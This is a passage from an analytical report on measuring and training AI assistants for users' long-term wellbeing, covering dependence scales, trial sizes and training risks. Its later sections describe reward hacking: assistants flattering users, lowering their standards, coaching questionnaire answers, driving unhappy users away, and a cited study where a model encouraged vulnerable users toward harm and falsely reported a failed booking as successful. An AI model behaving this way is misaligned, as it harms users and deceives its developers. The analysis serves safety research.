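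Kirk and Luettgau merged several scales into combined scores. This reduces random error and the number of separate tests, which helps when effects are small. But readers can't compare a combined score with the PHQ-9's cut-off of 10, or tell how many points on a depression scale a difference of 0.06 represents.

### Measuring dependence on AI

Loneliness and depression scales have no questions about AI, so they can't distinguish someone who depends on a chatbot from someone who is unhappy for other reasons. Newer scales, which adapt criteria from addiction research, are meant to make this distinction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, by Yu and colleagues, has 11 items about signs such as being preoccupied with ChatGPT, failing to cut down, neglecting tasks or sleep, hiding one's use, and turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

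In the sample that Yu's group used to validate the scale, people with higher scores also had more depression and distress. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, regard this as evidence that the scale measures more than frequent use. That interpretation is reasonable, but the correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Other researchers warn against treating heavy use as a disorder unless there is clear evidence of lost control, distress and impaired daily life. Someone who uses an assistant for eight hours a day at work may have no problem.

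Suh and colleagues gave an adapted ten-item version to 114 US adults. Its internal consistency was 0.87, so the items measure something coherent. Scores averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Most of the variation was therefore between people who disagreed with nearly every item and people who disagreed a little less strongly, so the study provides little evidence about serious dependence.

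The researchers had asked the same people a year earlier why they used AI. Those with stronger motives of any kind, whether to get things done, be entertained, have company or escape stress, later reported somewhat more problematic use. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (r = 0.69) than with how often people used it (r = 0.44). The first correlation is higher partly because the problematic use scale includes turning to AI to relieve bad feelings.

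Attachment to an AI differs from dependence on it. Suh's participants came from an earlier five-week trial in which 89 people used an assistant for emotional and social purposes for at least ten minutes a day and 60 carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to their assistants but did not report more dependence. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure the researchers compared.

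Questionnaires also depend on people noticing and admitting a habit. Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study. The 44% who did so reported more sadness about the conversations ending. The test is a useful check on self-report, but some of those who said goodbye were probably just being polite.

An AI developer who wanted to watch for growing dependence in individual users would need to know how much a user's scores on these scales vary when their dependence hasn't changed. Suh's study can't show this because it measured problematic use only once.

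### Few results for individuals

Most of the studies above report only averages or correlations, which can hide people who got worse. If 20 of 100 users improve by 3 points on the PHQ-9, 10 get worse by 6 points and the rest stay the same, the average change is zero.

Luettgau and colleagues are the main exception. They counted people who moved into the clinical range on two-question depression and anxiety scales, and people whose scores rose by at least two points, which they treated as reliable change. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group got worse by these standards. The rates were similar whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby, which is somewhat reassuring. But every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how many would have got worse without one.

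Luettgau's study could also have missed a modest difference, because its hobby group was only one of nine in a sample of 2,302. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 6% to 8%, a trial needs about 2,500 people in each of two groups. That rise would still be serious for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because 20,000 more people in every million would deteriorate.

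Hull and colleagues also found that by week 6, five of 218 participants had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 and four on the GAD-7. They compare this with a rate of 12% among people on waiting lists in other studies, but 87 of their 305 participants had no week-6 score. The PHQ-9 deterioration rate among all 305 would be under 2% if none of those 87 had deteriorated and 30% if all of them had. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, though people with missing scores tend to do worse.

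The studies also differ from routine outcome monitoring in how the answers were used. In most, the answers went to researchers for analysis. Ash's users filled in their questionnaires in the app to help them reflect, set goals and track their progress, but Hull and colleagues don't report that the chatbot changed its approach when someone's scores worsened.

Luettgau's trial came closer in one respect, because GPT-4o received participants' survey answers and other personal details before the conversation in half of the advice groups. These participants had slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up, by 0.05, than those whose model received no personal information, but they did no better than the hobby group. The model received this information only once, so it had no data on whether anyone later got better or worse.

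## Using repeated wellbeing measures to evaluate and adjust assistants

Only some parts of routine outcome monitoring exist for general-purpose assistants. Even an assistant that received its users' scores every week would lack most of what made Samira's scores useful.

| Part | In therapy | For general-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The client agrees to treatment and the questionnaires | Exists in research surveys and a few opt-in features |
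| Baseline | A score from before treatment | Missing for nearly everyone who already uses an assistant |
| Purpose | A problem the client wants to work on | Usually just the request in each conversation |
| Expected course | A curve based on earlier clients | Missing |
| Alert | A score beyond the limit | Exists for signs of crisis in a conversation, not for worsening scores |
| Someone able to act | A therapist, often with a supervisor | A parent or chosen contact, for some users |

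Consent is the easiest part to add, because a developer can ask for it in the settings. Users should be able to consent separately to each use of their answers, since someone may gladly take part in a study but not want the assistant to know their score. A baseline is harder to get, because someone who turns on a weekly check-in after two years with ChatGPT has no score from before they started using it, and may have turned the check-in on during a bad week.

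Wellbeing scores are difficult to interpret when people aren't using an assistant to improve their wellbeing. If a client in therapy for anxiety becomes more anxious, the therapy may need to change, but if this happens to someone who uses an assistant to translate contracts, the translations are probably not the cause.

The last two parts are mainly for emergencies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications to parents about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. It also announces a feature that will let adults name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI can notify when the adult may need support.

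### What AI companies measure now

Of these companies' published work, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes closest to outcome monitoring. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users of its assistant Claude in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with records of their use (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). Participants rated their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, their self-knowledge and their relationships.

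In the chat app, the amount of use was almost unrelated to any of the four ratings. People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all of them, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge. Even the largest correlation accounts for only 13% of the variation. Deliberate use and self-knowledge are also both self-reported, so people who like to think of themselves as in control may rate themselves highly on both.

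Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months. If that is typical, the expected course for assistant users would be nearly flat. Ratings of how capable people felt fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found that rising use of Claude did not explain the fall, and noted that many young people start school or a new job in September.

Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, which makes it hard to judge how large a fall of 0.09 is. Only 28% of the first group answered the second survey. Still, Anthropic asked the same people twice how their lives were going, which most company evaluations don't do.

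Most wellbeing evaluations examine the assistant's replies. Anthropic publishes results on sycophancy and on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 2026 it also offered $5 million for independent wellbeing evaluations. It wants them to involve clinical experts, reflect long conversations in which risk builds gradually, and test for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. OpenAI simulates extended conversations about mental health. Such tests can show whether a model responds well to someone in distress, but they don't measure how that person is doing a month later.

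Anthropic also analysed 1.5 million real conversations for "severe disempowerment", in which an AI shapes someone's beliefs, values or actions so much that it fundamentally compromises their judgement. It found the potential for this in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably, so thumbs-up ratings would be a poor way to detect them.

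Measures of use are also ambiguous, because a lonely user may come back every day and a therapy client who recovers stops coming. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, but it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes an optional dashboard that helps users examine their habits by showing what they use Claude for and when. Users can set quiet hours or a reminder to take a break, and it sometimes displays questions, such as what they want to keep doing themselves. The dashboard doesn't show wellbeing scores, and Anthropic doesn't use the information for any other purpose. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health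 and AI* (2026) lists crisis hotlines, break reminders and parental controls among its safeguards, but no repeated measure of how young users are doing.

### Comparing two versions of an assistant

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should judge at least one version of their assistants by users' later wellbeing. They would start with evaluation, asking people who opt in to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. For group studies, they suggest existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a short measure of several aspects of flourishing. They would add questions about the decision or behaviour under study.

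Follow-up answers alone can't show whether the assistant caused a change. Suppose Anthropic had released a new model in July, before the drop in how capable young people felt. Either the new model or the start of term could explain the drop. If Anthropic had kept a random half of the participants on the old model, both halves would have gone back to school in the same month. A clearly larger drop in one half would be evidence that the choice of model made a difference.

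A developer could run such a trial by inviting a random sample of users, explaining that it is comparing two versions of the assistant, and asking those who agree to fill in a practice questionnaire. They would answer again a week later, and using this second score as the baseline would avoid some of the inflated distress in first answers. Software would then randomly assign each person to one version for eight weeks. Everyone would answer after four and eight weeks, and again a month after the trial ends.

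The assistant never receives the answers. Researchers outside the product team compare everyone in the groups they started in, including people who stopped using the assistant. They compare averages and also count how many people got reliably worse. They should choose the main outcome before they see any results, because testing ten outcomes will often produce an apparent effect by chance.

The last follow-up is worth including because it can detect effects that appear only after the intervention ends. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks, the participants' feelings of competence and autonomy were no different from the control group's at the end. Two weeks later, both were 0.18 standard deviations higher. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey, however, so the delayed effect may not be real.

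Comparing two versions also can't show whether either is better than no assistant. A third group would have to go without one, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. They note that such experiments will become more necessary as people who have never used AI become rarer. Abstaining is hard to enforce, even with a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses, as in the trial's two-week group, where 81% of those who finished fully complied.

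### How many people a trial needs

By convention, researchers plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. At a 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

where d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the sample. The table also shows how many people each group must start with if 20% drop out, as in Zhao's trial, or if only 28% answer the final survey, as in Anthropic's study.

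| Effect size (d) | Final scores needed per group | Starting number with 20% dropout | Starting number if 28% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 170 | 220 | 620 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 870 | 2,490 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,960 | 5,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 7,840 | 22,400 |

The lower rows show the realistic effect sizes. Feedback to therapists has an average effect of 0.15, giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.10, and a month with a warm assistant instead of a cold one made no difference to emotional health. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT that compared three ways of talking to ChatGPT. With about 327 people in each group, the trial had 80% power to detect only differences of 0.22 or more.

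An effect of 0.05 is too small to detect in any one person. But if half of all users score above some cut-off for good wellbeing, an effect of that size would move about 2% of users across it, or 20,000 in every million. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so even the largest trial in the table would need only about one in 20,000 of them.

If baseline and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the baseline roughly halves the sample a trial needs, to about 800 people per group for an effect of 0.10 and 3,200 for 0.05. The trial needs more people if some participants don't use the version they are assigned. If a fifth of each group mostly use a competitor's assistant, a true effect of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08, which requires 2,450 people per group without baseline adjustment.

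When participants drop out, recruiting more people restores the sample size but doesn't remove the bias. If the worse version of an assistant drives away the users it makes unhappy, the answers of those who remain will make it look better than it is. A developer would do better to pay for final answers from a random sample of those who stopped responding than to recruit thousands of extra participants who may also drop out.

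Harm to a small share of users is even harder to detect. If one version makes 5% of users worse by 0.30 standard deviations and doesn't affect the others, the average effect is 0.015, and detecting it would take about 70,000 people per group. A trial that recruited only the vulnerable users would need about 170 per group. A developer worried about users who are lonely or depressed should study them separately.

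### Responding to one user's scores

If an assistant acts on each person's score, every measurement error can affect somebody. A single comparison against the 1.96 threshold would wrongly flag about 25,000 of a million users whose state hasn't changed.

Repeating the test produces more false flags. If software compares each monthly score with one baseline for a year, it will flag about 160,000 of the same million people at least once, assuming the errors are independent. The threshold also misses many real deteriorations. If another 50,000 people have really got worse and a single test catches half of them, it will flag 25,000 people correctly and 25,000 falsely.

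The safest response to a drop in a user's wellbeing score is to ask the user about it. Suppose Leila has opted in to having her wellbeing measured. She uses an assistant for job applications and sometimes talks to it at night, and her score has dropped sharply. The assistant could show her the previous and current scores and ask whether they match how she has been feeling. If she says that her father is in hospital, the score was accurate, but the drop may not be a reason to change the assistant. If she says that she has been talking to it until 2 a.m. most nights, they could agree on a time to stop.

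Anderson and colleagues also suggest watching conversations for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The assistant would first slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. It would make stronger suggestions or point to outside support only later. This order is sensible when so many flags are false, because a brief question takes a minute of each stable user's time, while a message to 25,000 relatives would frighten families and teach users to hide how they feel.

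A clinic's alert goes to a trained person who knows the client, will see them again soon and is responsible for what happens next. An assistant can ask good questions, but it can't prescribe medication or visit someone at home, and the user can close the chat. A trusted contact could visit, but usually couldn't offer treatment. In the trial where clients received feedback without their therapists being involved, questions and a standard message did not significantly reduce distress. An assistant could tailor its response to the user much more than that message did, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

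Companies could hire clinicians, which might be affordable for a limited group. Calling all 50,000 flagged people in the example for 20 minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten clinicians. If all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users took part and the same share were flagged, one round of calls would be a year's work for more than 9,000 clinicians. A company that uses the PHQ-9 also needs a way to respond immediately, including at night, to answers about self-harm.

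The developer should test any new response to flagged users with another randomised comparison. Because of regression to the mean, these users will tend to score better next time whatever the assistant does. The developer should therefore give a random half of them the new response, leave the others with the ordinary assistant, and handle emergencies in the same way for everyone.

### The case for an opt-in wellbeing mode

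Anderson and colleagues base their proposal on a mismatch between what people like to hear and what helps them later. They describe a user who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time, but repeating it for several weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. Ratings of single replies won't show this effect.

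They therefore want companies to offer at least one widely available mode aimed at long-term wellbeing. People would opt in to it, and the ordinary assistant would remain the default for tasks like coding. Users could also choose the assistant's role: a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks along with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Companies would disclose the aim of each mode and repeat the same tests after major updates.

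The trials of AI use support the first half of this argument, since people's mood after a conversation poorly predicted their wellbeing weeks later. The idea that a different way of talking would improve wellbeing has less support. Even large differences in an assistant's warmth had no lasting effect on emotional health. A coaching mode might do no better, which is a good reason to test it before advertising it as good for people.

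Anderson and colleagues answer several objections, including that following people over time is infeasible because the answers will be sparse, noisy and biased. They reply that companies already optimise for stand-ins such as engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking the effects. This shows that the present measures are poor, but it doesn't show that the new ones would work. Clinical services have had mixed success in collecting repeated scores. England's talking-therapy service has first and last scores for 98% of patients who finish treatment because answering is part of each appointment, while doctors in the PROMDEP trial recorded a second score for only 41% of patients. Response rates for an assistant are likely to be closer to 41%, or lower. A well-funded trial can chase missing answers, but an assistant mode that depends on regular scores won't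 work for people who rarely give them.

Privacy is also a concern, because a company that wants to measure long-term outcomes has a reason to collect more intimate data. The paper recommends collecting as little as possible, with consent and strong protection. The collapse of the Dutch benchmark, which reused scores that patients had given for their treatment, shows why consent must be specific. Independent analysis would also help. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and analysed aggregate data that the company collected for them. A similar arrangement could work for wellbeing trials, but outsiders would also need to check who was missing from the data.

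Other critics fear paternalism, since any definition of wellbeing involves contested values and coaching can become coercive. The proposed safeguards are choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule the assistant, though Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Good therapists similarly invite clients to question their scores. But a user who can reject a piece of advice still can't change what counts as success on the questionnaire. Letting users record their own goal beside the standard scale, as some therapy services do, would address the objection better than letting them overrule the assistant.

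The remaining objection is that companies could solve the problem with product features, such as reminders and selectable roles, without changing how they train the model. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for immediate approval to gradually make such features less effective, which is plausible but untested. The clinical evidence favours trying product changes first, because feedback had its largest effects when therapists also received tools for responding to it. Product changes are also easier to reverse than changes to the model. A trial could settle the question by comparing the ordinary assistant, the same model with the new features, and a model retrained for long-term wellbeing.

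## Risks of training assistants on users' wellbeing scores

Training an assistant on wellbeing scores is riskier than using them to evaluate it or adjust its features, because training changes the model for everyone who later uses it, including people who never filled in a questionnaire.

There seems to be no published study of an assistant trained on real users' wellbeing scores. Researchers have trained models on related signals, such as reactions to single messages and the emotions of simulated users. By analogy, their results show what could go wrong with wellbeing scores, but not how likely it is.

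### From questionnaire to reward signal

The developer would start by collecting scores, perhaps by asking users who opt in to fill in the WHO-5 once a month. It would then train a second model to predict a user's next score from their conversations, because the real scores would arrive weeks too late to judge new replies directly and most users would never give one. Finally, it would have the assistant write several replies to the same message, use the second model to predict the score that would follow each one, and train the assistant to make the replies with the highest predicted scores more likely.

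*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta has done all this with a simpler signal. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart, the "love" reaction, to any message, and they add one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, based on the reply and the conversation before it. They then trained the assistant on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety.

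Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the predicted change in hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test couldn't show whether the predictions would stay accurate once an assistant was learning to raise them.

Wellbeing scores would be harder to predict than heart reactions, because a WHO-5 score covers two weeks rather than a single message. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model.

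### One score for hundreds of replies

A monthly score doesn't show which replies helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a user receives 300 replies between two scores, and together they raise the second score by one point. If scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the replies have a combined effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which a trial with about 390 people per group could probably detect. If every reply contributed equally, the effect of a single reply would be 300 times smaller. Detecting it would require 300² times as many people, or about 35 million per group.

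The rest of the user's life also affects the score. Random events largely cancel out over many users, but regular patterns don't. People who ask for help with a wedding speech are probably happier than people who ask how to fight an eviction, and a model that predicts wellbeing would learn this. Its predictions would be accurate, but an assistant trained to raise the predicted score could learn to steer conversations away from evictions.

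An assistant could also raise the prediction by getting users to say less about their troubles. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user says their day is going badly. The original assistant ended its reply by asking what was on the user's mind. The reply with more predicted hearts ended by reassuring the user that tough times pass and listing resources. That might be good advice, but it gives the user less reason to explain what is wrong.

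A developer can test which of an assistant's habits affect users' wellbeing by randomly varying one at a time, such as how often it asks a follow-up question. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people per group, which is feasible for a large company, but only for a few habits. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model has been built and rarely influences how developers train it.

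### Raising the score without raising wellbeing

A single number can't show why it went up. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that reducing complex human goals to one reward gives very different behaviours the same value, and that training then favours whichever is easiest. An assistant trained on wellbeing scores has at least four easy ways to raise them.

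The assistant could flatter people. Someone who hears every evening that their novel is brilliant may feel cheerful for months, and cheerfulness is one of the things the WHO-5 measures. They may not be disappointed until publishers reject the book, long after training has rewarded the praise.

An assistant trained on wellbeing scores could raise them by lowering the user's standards. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate whether their life is close to their ideal, so they can score higher by wanting less. An assistant might, for example, persuade a lonely user that most adults have no close friends. The resulting change in the user's standards would be a harmful form of response shift that is hard to distinguish from the healthy acceptance that therapy sometimes aims for.

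An assistant trained on wellbeing scores could influence how users answer the questionnaire. A warm conversation just beforehand would raise scores, as would a remark about how much progress the user has made. Therapy staff in England reported pressure to coach patients on their answers. An assistant could learn to do something similar without being instructed to, if users who heard such remarks happened to give higher scores.

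Finally, it could change who answers. Suppose that over a month 500 of 1,000 users gain 3 points and the other 500 lose 3, so the average doesn't change. Of those who gained, 60% reply to the questionnaire, compared with 40% of those who lost:

| | Gained 3 points | Lost 3 points | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Users who replied | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total change among those who replied | +900 | −600 | +300 |

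The average change among those who replied is 300 ÷ 500, an apparent improvement of 0.6 points. If the reply rates were 80% and 20%, the apparent improvement would be 1.8 points. Half of all users reply in both cases, so a developer who watched only the overall response rate would not notice the difference.

An assistant could widen the gap by inviting people to check in after pleasant conversations, or by being so unhelpful to unhappy users that they leave. Counting missing scores as failures, as England's talking-therapy service does, would remove this incentive but reward the assistant for keeping people who no longer need it. Contacting a random sample of the people who didn't reply would be better. In the example, these people lost 0.6 points on average, so even 100 answers would usually reveal the problem.

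### What happened when models learned from users' reactions

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on simulated users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, some of whom approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model gave such replies. In another setting, it learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

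Most disturbingly, when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such harm would barely affect an average over all users. However, the researchers had made vulnerable users easy to recognise by giving them descriptions that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users are harder to recognise, and many would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal.

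Later results with real users have been milder. Meta randomly assigned users to the original assistant or one of two versions trained to earn hearts, which differed in how much weight the training gave to them:

| | Original | Moderate weight on hearts | High weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Drop in helpfulness score | – | 4% | 16% |

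The 28% increase in hearts was real, but it amounts to only about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. People often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Training on hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye, and the high-weight version sometimes did so repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Leaving early is a fairly harmless fault, and may even do some heavy users good, but few people would have thought to test for it.

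The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

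Each change to GPT-4o looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A wellbeing score added to an existing mixture of rewards could similarly seem harmless on its own but weaken a reward that was preventing some other fault.

Approval was also a poor guide to disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations. Wellbeing scores are supposed to correct for this by measuring longer-term effects, but they may not cover a long enough period. Cheng and colleagues studied how flattery affects users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). According to Denton and colleagues' summary, sycophantic AI can make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Anderson and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that it increases dependence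 on the AI.

If an assistant tells a user that a quarrel with a friend was entirely the friend's fault, the user may feel better for weeks, and a monthly score would reward the assistant for it. The friend doesn't fill in the questionnaire, so the score wouldn't count the harm to them. However, the *Science* paper's title refers to intentions, and people who say they won't apologise sometimes do.

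### How training magnifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically when training makes an unwanted behaviour more common. In an idealised version of the standard method, each possible reply ends up with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If replies that agree earn a reward of 1 and replies that correct the user earn 0, the model will agree 40% of the time when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2.

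Gentle training makes a behaviour more common if replies that show it receive higher rewards on average than replies that don't. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few flattering replies with exceptionally high rewards can make flattery more common even if honest replies receive more on average. In the researchers' experiments, rewards favoured agreement for a substantial share of prompts, and this predicted how the models' behaviour shifted.

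The formula applies to any behaviour and any reward. If predicted wellbeing is higher after reassuring replies than after honest ones, training will produce more reassurance, even if the difference comes from an error in the prediction. A behaviour can remain rare after training if the original model almost never shows it. For example, a model that agrees with the false belief 1% of the time would reach only 7% when β is 2.

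It is less clear how strongly people reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human preferences and found only a weak preference for validation. In the collection where it was strongest, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. Agreement was also often appropriate because the user was right. But the results differed greatly between groups of raters. When users made invalid moral claims or claims about other people, raters in one collection favoured agreeable replies by 23 percentage points, while those in another slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

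The same researchers trained a small model with an AI judge whose grading rules stressed values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that played down those values. The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause problems. But a developer who wanted to improve wellbeing would probably choose many of the same values.

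### Training on simulated emotions

*RLVER* (2025), by Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, is the closest published work to training a model on users' wellbeing. It rewards a model for improving the mood of simulated users. A language model plays these users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score becomes the reward for the whole conversation. The trained model's average on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of the time.

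This is an impressive gain, but the same simulator produced both the training reward and the evaluation score. On everyday conversations outside the training topics, again with simulated users, the score rose much less, from 37.8 to 62.1. The reward was also based on the user's mood at the end of a chat of at most ten turns, which is a poor guide to later wellbeing in real people.

Simulation makes credit assignment much easier because a researcher can replay the same moment with different replies. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a system that samples several replies, has a simulated user react to each, and rewards those that produce better emotions than the others. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) also counts the simulated user's emotions over the next few turns, giving later turns less weight.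 Nobody can replay a real person's month, and a simulated month would be only as good as the simulator's model of what makes people's lives go well.

Slingshot AI's Ash is a natural candidate for training on symptom scores because Hull and colleagues collected PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores from its users. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional article by Nebius, which supplies computing power for Ash, lists other rewards. The rewards it describes give the most weight to clinical experts' comparisons of replies, followed by signals from users and another AI model's judgement. The user signals include ratings and whether people return to the app, but those who recover may stop returning.

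### Signals that look further ahead

Anderson and colleagues want developers to train on longer-term outcomes as well as measure them, and suggest three kinds of signal that differ widely in cost.

The easiest measure to collect is a set of markers that a judge can score in a single reply, such as whether it helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to see another person's point of view, and offers sympathy without endorsing their version of events. Psychological research links such habits to wellbeing, but researchers still need to show that an assistant's replies produce the benefit. An assistant trained on these markers could also learn to mention the other person's point of view in every reply, whether or not it is useful.

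A more demanding option is a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out from what has been said so far. The reward for each reply is the change in the prediction. If the predicted outcome goes from 50 to 55, then 52, then 60, the rewards for the three replies are +5, −3 and +8, which add up to the overall change of 10. The assistant gets feedback after each reply, and it can't collect extra reward by making the prediction go up and down. But if the outcome is badly chosen, this method only helps the assistant reach it faster.

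The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole conversations by their results, such as whether users later regretted what they did. Developers would no longer need to work out how much each reply contributed to the result, but they would have to wait for users' answers and would have the same problem with missing data. They would also miss bad advice when users never learn it was bad, because those users wouldn't regret following it.

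The markers look like the best place to start because they don't require anyone's private scores, and reviewers can see exactly what the training rewards. A developer could test each marker in a randomised trial before training on it.

Measuring outcomes over a longer period does not by itself protect users. Denton and colleagues note that recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", which platforms mostly measured by whether users stayed. Pursuing retention can leave problems such as addiction unaddressed or make them worse.

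### Limits on what training can trade away

When rewards are added together, a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and predicted wellbeing a weight of 0.3, a reply that loses 3 points of helpfulness still earns a higher total reward if it gains more than 7 points of predicted wellbeing. A constraint on helpfulness prevents this trade-off. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for hearts only among replies that are already very helpful, which should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and prevent it when they aren't. They haven't reported a test of this.

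Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model more sycophantic, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires someone to recognise when the user's belief is false. That is feasible for arithmetic but much harder when a user says that her sister has always been jealous of her.

Developers can also give user feedback less weight in training. Meta's moderate version earned more hearts than the original without the constant farewells, although it still said "bye" almost three times as often. Constraints and lower weights are worth using, but a constraint only prevents faults that somebody has anticipated, so developers also need ways to notice other faults.

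### Measures that stay out of training

Once a developer trains an assistant on users' WHO-5 scores, a higher score is no longer good evidence that users are better off. Even in psychotherapy, the benefit of feedback was less than half as large in studies that measured it with a different questionnaire from the one used for feedback, and training would probably optimize for the score more strongly than a therapist does.

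Independent measures can reveal such a gap. A developer that trained on monthly WHO-5 scores could also collect loneliness ratings and interviews by clinicians who don't know which version a person used, and keep both out of training. It could question users again several months after they stopped using that version, when any temporary lift in mood should have faded. If WHO-5 scores rose and nothing else improved, the developer should suspect that training caused the gap. Adding another questionnaire isn't enough, because a user whose standards have dropped may answer every questionnaire more positively.

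A study of psychiatric interviews shows how independent checks can work, though it didn't involve wellbeing scores. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated patients, with an AI grader supplying the reward. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients, and 15 others rated the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted the interview. The raters scored the trained model higher in 46 of 60 pairs, so the improvement was not limited to the AI grader's scores. They also found that it recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of its interviews, which a rising reward would not have revealed.

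Held-out measures can become less reliable with repeated use. If a harmful model has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, a developer who keeps adjusting and retesting has a 64% chance of getting a false pass within 20 independent attempts. Training on material that resembles the test can also make it less reliable. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into training, their models scored better on safety tests but remained almost as manipulative with the simulated users. Developers should therefore check held-out measures rarely, replace some of them over time, and have people outside the product team manage them.

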